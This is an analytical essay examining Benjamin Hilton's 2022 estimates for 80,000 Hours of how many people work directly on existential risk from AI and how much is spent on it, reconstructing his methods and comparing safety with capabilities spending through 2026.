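# Benjamin Hilton's estimates of the size and funding of the AI safety field

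## What did Hilton estimate, and why does the size of the field matter?

Benjamin Hilton, then a research analyst at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI in 2022. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Hilton also estimated that around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, when AI developers were spending billions on making their systems more powerful. Both figures are rough. He used them to argue that the problem was neglected, meaning that few people and little money went to it, and that someone choosing a career could therefore do an unusual amount of good by working on it.

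80,000 Hours advises people who want to do good through their work, and much of its advice rests on a ranking of global problems. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the charity says that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact by more than 100. It makes its case for each problem in an article called a problem profile, and it published its profile on AI in August 2022. Hilton (2022) introduced the profile in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He described it as the charity's longest and most in-depth profile so far.

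The profile mainly gave Hilton's own views. Arden Koehler, the website's director, edited it and Howie Lempel, the chief executive, reviewed it, and both broadly agreed with its conclusions. So "we estimate" refers to one analyst's work, published under his employer's name. Hilton had earlier been a policy adviser in the UK's Cabinet Office, Treasury and Department for International Trade, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. His forum biography lists a later post as Head of Alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

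In August 2022 the profile put the number of people in the field at 300, about two thirds of them in technical AI safety, which is research on how to build AI systems that do not behave dangerously. Hilton raised the figure to 400 on 19 December 2022 because he had redone the estimate, not because the field had grown by a third in four months. He explained the change to forum readers the following month in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). His 90% confidence interval, the range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number, ran from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 worked on technical AI safety and the rest on strategy, governance research and advocacy.

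Hilton counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spent half their working week on the problem counted as one. Direct work meant research, engineering, strategy, governance and advocacy aimed at reducing existential risk from AI. He excluded people still training for such jobs, and when a reader of the August announcement asked how the number could be so low, he answered that he wouldn't count even the time he had spent writing the profile. He put operations and other support staff in a separate estimate of about 800 for complementary roles, which he called highly uncertain. Adding them would triple the total, so repeating the 400 without the word "directly" changes his claim.

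### Why headcount bears on priority

The profile rated AI risk on the three factors that 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three so that they multiply to the thing a job-seeker wants to know:

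good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The number of people in the field affects the last bracket. In a field of 400, one more person is an increase of 0.25%. 80,000 Hours gives medicine in the United States as an example of a crowded field. It has over 850,000 doctors, so one more is an increase of about 0.0001%.

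That difference only matters if each extra percent does roughly the same good whatever the size of the field. 80,000 Hours assumes something close to this. People take the best opportunities first, so later work yields less, and the framework article says that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the same framework, explains that this means each doubling of resources solves a similar fraction of the problem. Going from 100 people to 200 would then achieve about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The framework article doesn't derive the value of an extra person, but it follows from the logarithm. If progress equals k × ln N, where N is the headcount and k is a constant that reflects solvability, one more person adds about k/N, so the value of an extra person is proportional to 1/N.

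On Hilton's numbers, going from 300 people to 400 cuts the value of one more person by 25%. That value is five times as high at the low end of his interval, 200 people, as at the high end, 1,000.

The interval from 200 to 1,000 people is a fivefold range, which is small by the standards of 80,000 Hours' framework. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 gets 6. On that scale, 300 people come to about 7.05, 400 people to about 6.8, and the whole interval covers 1.4 points. The $50 million comes to 6.6, so the staff and funding estimates roughly agree, though they are for different years. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of 3 points or less between two problems' total scores as something of a close call.

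The scale of the problem was much less certain than the headcount. The profile's guess was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years, but some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. That is a spread of at least a hundredfold, or 4 points, so a rough headcount was good enough. Hilton agreed, writing that going from 300 to 400 was a large proportional change, but that the field was still highly neglected and the change didn't seem likely to affect decisions much.

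The formula does not include the billions that developers spend on capabilities. That spending may affect the scale of the problem, since more of it could bring dangerous systems sooner. But under the 1/N rule, a field of 400 people is equally neglected whether developers spend $1 billion or $100 billion.

This model is a simplification, and it doesn't fit some problems. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, gives the example of a problem that needs a single breakthrough. If the breakthrough requires a fixed amount of work, someone has to put in every hour of it, and the last hour is worth as much as the first, so the value of an extra hour doesn't depend on N. That seems right when the amount is known. Nobody knows it for AI, though, and if every order of magnitude is about equally likely, each doubling of total effort raises the chance of success by the same amount,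 so returns are logarithmic again. But total effort here means all the work done before the dangerous systems arrive, past and future, and a headcount for 2022 is a poor measure of that.

The model also treats people as interchangeable. Hilton told the reader who was surprised by the estimate of 300 that the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had very few senior people who could help others enter. A newcomer who has to wait for a supervisor probably adds less than the rule implies, and an experienced researcher who can supervise five newcomers adds more.

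N also leaves out some relevant work. Gavin Leech's 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* cites two earlier estimates from 80,000 Hours. In 2017 the charity estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. In 2019 it put spending at less than $50 million a year for "the field of AI safety or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks" (risks of biological disasters on a global scale). Leech thought figures like these were too low, because academics with no connection to effective altruism work on topics such as robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy) and transparency (whether people can see what a system has learned), and some of that work should help with more advanced systems. He doubted that this changed the problem's priority, since even the larger field was tiny compared with investment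 in AI capabilities.

80,000 Hours deliberately leaves out such indirect effort. It argues that doubling direct effort will help less with a problem that other people are already solving incidentally, so it accounts for indirect effort under solvability instead. This works as long as whoever scores solvability makes the adjustment. The profile rated the problem "moderately tractable", with high uncertainty, which is too vague to show whether Hilton made that adjustment.

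The older figures don't make a good time series. The 2017 estimate was about making AI safe, so its nearest match in 2022 is the 300 or so people in technical AI safety, not the full 400. If the two definitions are close enough to compare, the field at least tripled in five years, and under the 1/N rule the value of an extra person fell by two thirds or more. The funding figures are even harder to compare. The 2019 wording doesn't make clear whether the $50 million is a ceiling for the two causes together or for each, so comparing it with the $50 million for 2020 doesn't show whether funding grew. Leech also quotes a 2018 total of only $9.09 million from the researcher Seb Farquhar, which left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Differences in definition can easily change these totals by more than a year or two of growth does.

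### How many people would be enough?

Two days after Hilton posted the new estimate, a forum reader called Sanjay asked how many people *should* be working on the problem. Sanjay guessed that Hilton wanted lots more, but didn't think a reader of the profile could tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000.

The field should stop growing when one more person would do as much good on some other problem. In the 1/N model, the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to N, the number of people already in the field. So if the next recruit would do 1.25 times as much good in AI safety as elsewhere, the field should grow by a factor of 1.25, from 400 people to 500. For 500,000 to be the right size, the recruit would have to do 1,250 times as much good. The ideal size is scale times k, divided by the value of an extra person elsewhere, so it doesn't depend on the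 current headcount.

So a low count alone can't show how many people a problem needs. A field may be small because the world has overlooked it, or because there is little for more people to do. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the framework article that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others are neglecting the area for bad reasons. Another reader asked Hilton to add similar estimates for other causes. Those would have made the 400 figure easier to interpret and helped with ranking problems, but they would not have answered Sanjay's question.

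In October 2025, Stephen McAleese, whose own headcount had been one of the inputs to Hilton's 400, suggested in a reply to Hilton's post that the field seemed to need at least a few thousand FTE. He based this on the resources that similar problems in history had taken. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 4,000, the field in 2022 was five to ten times too small.

This at least gives the argument a target number, which the profile did not. But it is hard to reconcile with the 1/N model. A minimally sufficient number implies a threshold that the field has to reach, whereas under logarithmic returns no number is sufficient and each new person adds a bit less than the last. The number also depends heavily on which historical problems one thinks are similar. If people could work on those problems for decades, with failures along the way, they may be a poor guide to a problem where the first serious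 failure could be permanent.

Someone who wants a bigger field may still value an extra person less. Two people could both accept Hilton's estimate of 400 but disagree about how many more researchers are needed. If one believes another 100 would finish the job, each of them is worth about a hundredth of what remains. If the other believes it will take 40,000, that person wants a field a hundred times the size Hilton estimated but values the next recruit hundreds of times less than the first person does.

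## How did Hilton arrive at 400 people?

Hilton's first figure, the 300 people in the August 2022 profile, took him three to four hours and came from a single source, AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. For each organisation in the database, he guessed what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on existential risk from AI. His 90% confidence interval was about 100 to 1,500 people.

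The database was an unreliable basis for a headcount. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017, and according to its description, AI Watch has no firm criteria for inclusion. Rice looked for public output on AI safety, which could be a paper, a Facebook post or a substantive blog comment, and also added people who did general work such as office management. Rice listed everyone at an organisation when it wasn't clear who worked on safety. Many entries had no start or end date, so some of the people listed may have left long before. All of this inflates a raw count. But the database also left people out, and Rice thought they were mostly individual researchers, former staff and interns. Hilton's method couldn't correct for missing researchers, though it could correct for office managers on the list.

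Hilton spent about two days on the December revision. Nearly all of the increase to 400 was in technical AI safety, which grew from about 200 people to about 300, while governance, strategy and advocacy stayed at about 100.

### Whom he counted

Hilton defined AI safety work narrowly. Besides leaving out trainees, he counted only time spent on risks that could be existential. He excluded wider work on AI safety and AI ethics as indirect, though he thought a lot of it was relevant to those risks. He also excluded machine learning engineers building systems that safety researchers might use, unless the systems were mainly for safety research. He didn't count people working on institutional decision-making, preventing war between great powers or building the effective altruism movement either, even though their work might affect the chance of an AI catastrophe.

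Hilton also told the reader who found 300 surprisingly low that the effective altruism movement was small. He guessed that it had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom one or two thousand focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and said that 10% of "these people" working full-time on AI seemed like a lot. The 10% figure doesn't match either group, since 300 is 3% of 10,000 and 15 to 30% of the smaller group. But if the smaller group is the right comparison, his point is stronger, because the share is above the 10% that already seemed like a lot to him.

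After 80,000 Hours published the new estimate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, a commenter there raised a different objection, to the word "directly". The commenter argued that many researchers outside the count do work that is technically indistinguishable from the work of people inside it, and that there is little consensus about which work reduces existential risk. The commenter also worried that AI researchers who were starting to take the risk seriously would hear that they didn't count.

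This objection seems right about measurement. Two people could write near-identical papers on making systems robust to noisy inputs, and Hilton's rules might count only one of them because their goals differed. He admitted that the boundary was uncertain. The 400 is best understood as a count of people who were deliberately working on the problem, and we can infer little from it about how much useful work others were doing unintentionally.

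### The three inputs

For the December estimate, Hilton made three counts and combined them. For the first, he went through AI Watch again, this time using each organisation's total staff, its staff in 2022 and its number of researchers.

For the second, he adapted Gavin Leech's 2020 model from *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He split Leech's list of organisations into technical and governance work, changed Leech's figure for the relevant share of academic computer science to fit his own definitions, and added a similar estimate for academics in other subjects.

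The third was a new count in Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, questions to employees, publication records and LinkedIn. The largest technical groups on the list were the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 25 people, and DeepMind and OpenAI with 20 each. Another 80 people came under "other". The technical list added up to 277 and the non-technical list to 86, for a total of 363. McAleese rounded these figures to 300, 100 and 400. The range of 140 to 761 is the sum of the lower and upper bounds for every row, so the true total would be at one end only if McAleese's estimates were all too high or all too low. Hilton made minor changes to how McAleese had categorised organisations.

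These are the figures Hilton gave for each input, in FTE, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last column adds the two means.

| Input | Technical AI safety | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. With estimates that differ by large ratios, this gives less influence to one very high number than an ordinary average does. He linked to a rough spreadsheet, but his post doesn't set out the sums, so the following is a reconstruction from the table:

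technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

governance: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The total is 419 people, 74% of whom do technical work. That fits Hilton's published figures of "around 400" and "about three quarters", so he probably used a very similar method.

Other reasonable ways of combining the inputs don't change the total much. Pooling the three totals instead of the two categories gives 435, and an ordinary average gives 458. Equal weighting counts the least certain input as much as the others. Giving more weight to inputs with narrower intervals lowers the total to about 380. Dropping the Leech input lowers it to about 340.

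Roughly two thirds of the increase from 300 came from Leech's count, which tried to count academics. The second pass through AI Watch gave 347, up from 300 in the first. Including McAleese's count brings the estimate to about 340, and including Leech's as well raises it to 419.

Growth in the field can't explain much of the increase from 300 to 400. McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers had been growing by about 28% a year. At that rate, 300 people in late August would have become about 324 by 19 December, so Hilton was right to call the change an improved estimate. The field grew a lot later, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese's update, puts it at about 1,100 FTE.

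The interval is harder to reconstruct. Hilton said only that he combined the intervals by assuming that the distributions were approximately lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each number follows a bell curve. Taking geometric means of the lower ends and of the upper ends, then adding the two categories, gives 146 to 1,083. This assumes that the three inputs are all wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 220 to 715. Hilton's published range of 200 to 1,000 lies between the two. (The lognormal assumption is rough as well. Three of the six means in the table are below the geometric midpoint of their own interval, which can't happen with a true lognormal distribution.)

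The wider range seems more appropriate because Hilton adjusted all three inputs to fit the same definitions. If he defined "direct" work too narrowly, all three would be too low, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error.

### The 800 people in complementary roles

Hilton estimated support staff from AI Watch data alone. He took the organisations with enough data, worked out the ratio of researchers to staff at each in 2022, and applied the average ratio to the whole field. This gave a mean of 770 FTE, which he rounded to 800, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

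The bottom of that interval isn't believable. An interval that starts at 2 implies a 5% chance that the entire field had no more than two support staff, but according to McAleese, AI Impacts, a small research group, had two alone. The low end is probably there because Hilton modelled the ratio with a bell curve, and a wide enough curve includes cases where almost nobody at these organisations works in support.

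The mean of 770 support staff is also odd. It implies nearly two support staff for each of the 419 direct workers, whereas AI Impacts had one per researcher. The higher ratio may be right for larger organisations, but a handful of ratios from a database with missing dates can't establish it. The estimate supports little more than the claim that there could have been as many support staff as researchers, or more.

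### Missing people and shared errors

On 18 November 2022, a month before the revision, forum user jskatt wrote that AI Watch "seemed very bad". It lacked several well-known researchers, including Mark Xu and John Wentworth, and jskatt couldn't find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI. This contradicts Rice's statement that the site covered the main organisations. Since AI Watch was the only source for the figure of 300, jskatt found it strange that such prominent introductory material relied on it.

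The missing organisations were small, though. McAleese's figures for them are 10, 2, 4 and 10 people, so they add 26 to a count of about 300. Missing individuals probably matter more. McAleese's "other" row consists of 80 people who didn't belong to any listed organisation, and a search through AI Watch's organisations would miss them. Hilton's technical figure from AI Watch is 71 lower than his figure from McAleese, so they could account for the whole gap.

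That row may also make the estimate too high, because it includes master's and PhD students and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Hilton's rules exclude people who are still learning, but his adapted technical total of 267 is only 10 below McAleese's 277, so he can't have removed many of them. Taking out all 80 would cut the pooled total from 419 to about 384.

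McAleese's governance figures also drew criticism from a commenter called Mauricio, who argued that about 55 non-technical researchers was more accurate than the 93 McAleese then had, because several of the listed policy institutes did little work on AI safety. McAleese accepted some of these corrections and revised the count to 86. Replacing Hilton's 81 with 55 would lower the pooled total to about 406.

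These corrections have so little effect because each category's pooled figure is the cube root of the product of three inputs, so doubling one input raises it by only 26%. An error common to all three inputs affects the pooled figure in full, so it matters whether the inputs were independent.

The estimates were partly separate. Leech looked at AI Watch's raw count of 778 people when sizing the field, but warned that it contained many false positives and used other lists alongside it. McAleese compared the finished count with Hilton's 300 and found the two similar. The comparison didn't add Hilton's data to the count, though knowing the earlier figure may have made 363 look about right. The close agreement between the AI Watch and McAleese totals, 347 and 348, is weaker evidence than it looks. One has 151 people in governance and the other 81, and the totals match only because an almost equal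 difference in the number of people outside governance offsets that gap.

Several other estimates from 2022 were lower. McAleese cites one of 100 to 200 full-time technical researchers, another of about 150, and a Twitter thread in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested about 100. Todd replied that the thread was off the top of his head and that his latest figure was 300, though he thought this more likely too high than too low. Hilton's figure of 312 technical researchers is therefore at the upper end of estimates from people close to the field.

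### The academics

Leech's argument could change the number by much more than any of these corrections. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and proposed a formula for the share of their work that was relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making today's systems reliable. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, which for Leech meant controlling an AI system at least as capable as people in every area. The first term covers capabilities work that helps long-term safety through short-term safety, and the second covers short-term safety work itself.

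Leech then discounted the result by 80%, counting each unit of this work as a fifth of a unit of work aimed explicitly at the problem. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of academic AI work is on capabilities, 10% is on short-term safety, and both overlaps are 10%. SR is then 1.8%. In a field of 90,000, that is 1,620 people, or 324 after the discount, which is not far short of Hilton's whole estimate. Academics would match 400 dedicated people with an SR of only about 2.2%.

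SL appears in both terms, so the whole estimate of the academic contribution depends on it. If researchers learn nothing about controlling far more capable systems from making current ones reliable, that contribution is zero however many academics there are.

Some readers thought Leech was too generous. The commenter Buck expected the core problems to need "really focused attention", so people trying to do something else would rarely help much with them. Buck guessed that researchers connected to effective altruism did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and thought this implied a discount well above 80%. Another commenter, Vojta, was unsure whether working without the risk in mind made research 10% or 98% less useful. At a 98% discount, academics would match 400 dedicated people only if about 22% of their work were relevant, which is hard to believe.

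Leech's examples give some support to the sceptics. In the essay, Leech listed academic ideas from about two decades that had turned out to matter for safety, including inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. But Leech judged two pieces of work from the much smaller dedicated field, both in a review of 2019 alone, to be more significant than any of these. Buck pointed out that this fitted badly with the claim that academia contributed about as much as the dedicated field. Leech answered that the list was only what had come to mind, and later summed up the discussion with "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

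That verdict seems fair. By the formula, a small relevant fraction of a huge field can rival a tiny dedicated one, but nobody has measured the fraction. Todd gave another reason to doubt, as Leech did, that unrelated work changed the problem's priority: nearly every problem benefits from such work, so counting it would lower AI's rank only if AI benefited more than other problems did.

Hilton's use of the model is a little awkward, given his rule against counting indirect work. He said he adjusted the academic share to fit his definitions, so the 580 should include only academics working directly on existential risk. But it is more than twice either of the other technical figures, and its interval runs to 1,848. Either AI Watch and McAleese both missed hundreds of these academics, or the 580 includes some indirect work.

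### Would more work have helped?

Hilton expected the errors in a rough estimate to cancel out to some extent. He thought the remaining errors came mainly from poor data and judgement calls that more effort wouldn't fix. He also meant the interval to cover uncertainty about definitions, and asked whether it would be truthful, "across a distribution of plausible definitions", to give a certain number as the size of the field. Even a perfect list of everyone's name and job would therefore have narrowed his range without reducing it to a single number.

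He was probably too pessimistic about the data. McAleese read websites and asked around, and found organisations that jskatt couldn't find in AI Watch. Forum users corrected several entries within days. But this hardly matters to someone choosing between problems. If the value of one more person is proportional to 1/N, counting 458 people instead of 340 lowers that value by about a quarter. Only the academics could make a much larger difference, and that depends on how much their work helps, which he couldn't have learned from more counting.

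## How did Hilton compare safety spending with AI capabilities spending?

Hilton put much less work into his spending estimates than into his headcount estimate. In a note to the August 2022 summary, he explained how he estimated the "billions" that developers spent on capabilities, but the forum version gives no source for the $50 million spent on safety.

When Hilton updated the profile in March 2023, he put the new headcount of 400 in the summary but kept the 2020 safety spending figure of $50 million. The two figures were two years apart, in a field that was growing quickly.

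Earlier tallies help show whether $50 million is plausible. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated funding in 2016 at about $6.6 million, including significant contributions from DeepMind and Google Brain. *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP*, an essay that used Farquhar's database, estimated about $9 million a year. Of this, $5 million went to 24 technical research projects with a median budget of $100,000, and the rest went to related work such as recruitment. Reaching $50 million by 2020 would have taken more than fivefold growth in a few years, which is possible because the typical project was so small that a few large grants would be enough. But 80,000 Hours had already used "less than $50 million" in 2019, for a category that also mentioned biological risks, so the 2020 figure could be a round number rather than a tally.

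### From DeepMind to the whole world

Hilton said the most relevant capabilities figure he could find was DeepMind's 2020 expenses, which were around £1 billion according to its annual report. He expected most of this to advance capabilities, since DeepMind's main goal was to build powerful, general AI systems. He guessed that DeepMind accounted for about 10% of the world's capabilities spending, because there were many AI companies in the US and a large effort in China. That gives £10 billion, or about $13 billion at the average exchange rate for 2020.

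The 10% figure is a guess. DeepMind had many competitors, which is a good reason to think its share was well below 100%, but doesn't favour 10% over 5% or 20%. Using 5% would double the total, and using 20% would halve it.

Hilton estimated that the world spent between $1 billion and $340 billion a year on AI capabilities. The bottom of this range is too low, because DeepMind alone spent about $1.3 billion. Even if every other developer spent nothing on capabilities, DeepMind would have had to spend more than a fifth of its money on something else for the total to be $1 billion.

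The top of the range, $340 billion, is the total revenue of the AI sector in 2021. Companies use much of their revenue to run and sell existing products, or keep it as profit, so only part of it pays for building more powerful systems. Revenue isn't strictly an upper bound on that spending, since companies can also spend investors' money. This probably didn't matter for the whole sector in 2021, because so much of the $340 billion came from business that had little to do with frontier research.

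### Twenty times or a hundred?

Hilton ends his note by claiming that even $1 billion in capabilities spending would be "around 100 times the amount spent on reducing risks from AI". But $1 billion is 20 times the $50 million figure for safety spending. A ratio of 100 would require safety spending of $10 million or capabilities spending of $5 billion.

80,000 Hours had used a similar multiple before Hilton did. *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a 2020 critique by Sadoff, quotes its earlier claim that "over 100 times as much" money went on developing AI as on researching and shaping its governance. The safety figure in that discussion was $9 million, and $1 billion is about 110 times that. Hilton may have carried the multiple over without updating it, but nothing in his note confirms this. The March 2023 summary doesn't give a multiple.

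The error makes little difference to his argument, because he didn't believe the $1 billion figure. These are the ratios under different assumptions, all using $50 million for safety:

| Assumption about capabilities spending | Amount | Ratio to safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Hilton's range | $1 billion | 20 |
| DeepMind was 20% of the total | $6.4 billion | 130 |
| DeepMind was 10% (Hilton's guess) | $12.8 billion | 260 |
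| DeepMind was 5% | $25.6 billion | 510 |
| AI sector revenue in 2021 | $340 billion | 6,800 |

The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is above 100 unless DeepMind accounted for more than about a quarter of the world's capabilities spending. Hilton's figure of "100 times" is therefore wrong for the case he applied it to and too low for the case he thought most likely.

### What belongs on each side

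Hilton acknowledged that DeepMind also worked on AI safety but didn't estimate how much it spent on it. It isn't clear whether the $50 million includes safety teams inside companies, as Farquhar's count did. This probably made little difference in 2020. McAleese counted about 20 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2022. If each cost $1 million a year including computing, which seems high, they would add $20 million to safety spending and lower the central ratio from about 260 to 180.

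Some research may count as both safety and capabilities work. Sjlver, a reader of the August announcement, argued that work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and robustness makes AI systems more useful, so companies will deploy more of them sooner. Hilton agreed that people should worry about such effects, but a world without this research didn't seem safer to him. Gan (2026) also treats the overlap as a real difficulty in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power. If Sjlver is right, money spent on interpretability isn't purely safety spending, and the ratio overstates how much money goes to safety.

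Hilton also left open whether advances in hardware and data collection count as capabilities spending. Including them would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. But developers' computing bills already cover chips, so adding a chipmaker's revenue to a developer's expenses would count some money twice. He asked the same question about anything that produces economic growth and so attracts more investment later. That definition could include even the cost of answering customers' questions.

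### The figures in 2026

Developers now spend far more than Hilton's estimate for 2020. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies costs of about $20.9 billion in three months, more than Hilton's central guess for the whole world in a year. (Adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares, so the full amount is probably higher.)

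Anthropic's costs were about half as large. According to press reports collected by Augment Pulse, a market newsletter, the company had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $10.9 billion for the second. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, so its projected costs were about $10.3 billion.

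Both totals include serving customers, sales and administration, so they cover much more than capabilities spending. Gan cites estimates that research and development accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but those include serving free users and internal use. If research made up half of each company's total costs, the two would together be spending about $62 billion a year on research at these quarterly rates. This assumes that salaries and other costs are split between research and other work in roughly the same way as compute.

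The best worldwide estimate of safety spending is an older one by McAleese. He used grant databases to estimate that spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million a year, the Indian newspaper DT Next reported. That is about double Hilton's figure for 2020, though the two may not cover the same spending.

US government money would add little to McAleese's total. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention $20 million in safety grants from the National Science Foundation in 2023. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a petition for more government spending and so not a neutral source, puts the US AI Safety Institute's budget at $10 million. Even if McAleese's total leaves out both amounts, adding them brings it only to about $130 million. A complete figure would also need other governments' spending, including the UK AI Security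 Institute's.

Dividing $62 billion by $100 million gives a ratio of about 600. This isn't a fair comparison because the $62 billion includes the companies' own safety research, which the $100 million excludes. If the companies spend 1% of their research money on safety, that is about $620 million a year, six times as much as all the grants, and counting it as safety spending lowers the ratio to about 85. In Gan's starting scenario, safety gets 5% of a company's compute and capabilities research gets 50%. If the two companies divide their research money in the same proportions, the ratio is about 10.

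Gan's 5% is an assumption. OpenAI promised in 2023 to put 20% of the compute it had secured by then into aligning superintelligent systems over four years, but we can't infer from that what it actually spent. So the ratio in 2026 could be anywhere from about 10 to about 600, depending mostly on how much the companies spend on safety, which they know much better than anyone else does. In 2020 the companies' safety teams made only a small difference to Hilton's figure, but they may now account for most of the world's safety spending.

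### Does the ratio measure neglectedness?

Sadoff objected that global spending in a parallel field is "a poor benchmark for gauging neglectedness". She argued that the cost of good policy varies immensely, so $9 million wasn't necessarily too little just because AI developers spent far more. Her objection seems right under 80,000 Hours' own definition of neglectedness, which leaves out what developers spend.

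The ratio is more informative if safety has to keep pace with capabilities. In Gan's model, what researchers learn from dedicated safety compute depends on its share of total compute, not the absolute amount. They therefore learn less from a fixed amount of safety compute as the total grows. That would be realistic if researchers had to repeat most of their work on each new system. If most of what they learn carries over, the absolute amount is a better guide. Some of the work probably has to be repeated and some carries over, since people have to rerun safety tests on every new model but don't have to reinvent the tests.

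Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use, which would cap the ratio of capabilities to safety spending at 2. This is a standard for developers, and a job-seeker can't use it to estimate how much good one more researcher would do.

Another approach is to compare safety spending with the amount the problem would justify, which the economist Charles Jones estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, at least 1% was justified. He also ran 10 million simulations with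 different assumptions, and Stanford GSB (2026) reports that optimal spending came out at slightly more than 8%. DT Next calculates that McAleese's $100 million is 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified, which implies a target of about $330 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley's figure is far lower. They guess that AI safety and governance might cost the US government up to $10 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year. That is ten times McAleese's total, while Jones's target is more than 3,000 times McAleese's total. The gap is so large because Shulman and Thornley are pricing research and policy work that a government could fund now, while Jones is working out how much a reduction in risk would be worth. According to DT Next, he doesn't suggest how anyone would spend so much.

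Jones's method would also justify heavy spending on other problems. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post from October 2025, pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people, can save a life for about $5,000. The figure in Jones's calculation is $10 million, which is 2,000 times as much. So his result is a reason to think that society spends too little on AI risk, but it doesn't show that the next dollar is best spent there.

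AI safety may be shorter of people than of money. 80,000 Hours' *Will AI take power* podcast page advertises an interview with Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at the funder Coefficient Giving. Nadeau is looking for people to start new safety nonprofits and can offer early grants of $200,000 to $2 million, but the hard part is "finding people to take the money". If that is typical, safety spending is low partly because too few people can use the money well, and one more capable founder would add more than you would expect from the budget figures.

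## How were the figures cited, and what has replaced them?

Hilton qualified his estimate with a wide interval and the word "directly", but many people who repeated it left out one or both. The title of his January 2023 forum post included "(directly)". The title of the LessWrong version referred only to people "working on reducing AI risk", without "directly" or "existential", though the text still had his definitions and interval.

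The earlier figure of 300 had already spread by then. In November 2022, effective altruism's official introduction put the number of people in AI safety at about 300 and cited AI Watch among its sources. McAleese quoted the 300 in his 2022 count, keeping Hilton's interval but omitting the word "directly". Another introductory essay, *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment*, mentions hearsay estimates of 70 to 300 people without giving a source.

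In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) compared a plausible 100,000 machine learning capabilities researchers with 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 300 to 1. His 300 could be Hilton's old total or the technical part of the revised estimate, but only the second was still current in March 2023. The 100,000 is less certain. McAleese thought the true number was far lower if it included only people who push the state of the art forward. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI. McAleese's later count found about 600 technical safety researchers, which would make the ratio at most 17 to 1.

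On 15 March 2024 a forum user called Vaipan asked what had happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number, which Vaipan dated to 2020. The headcount was for 2022, and Vaipan may have confused its date with that of the 2020 spending figure in the profile's summary. McAleese replied that he had estimated 400 himself in 2022, and suggested updating it with his model's growth rate of 28% a year, which gives about 580 people by March 2024. He suspected that academia had grown faster and that the real number could be much higher. The 400 is hard to trace because he and Hilton had both published it.

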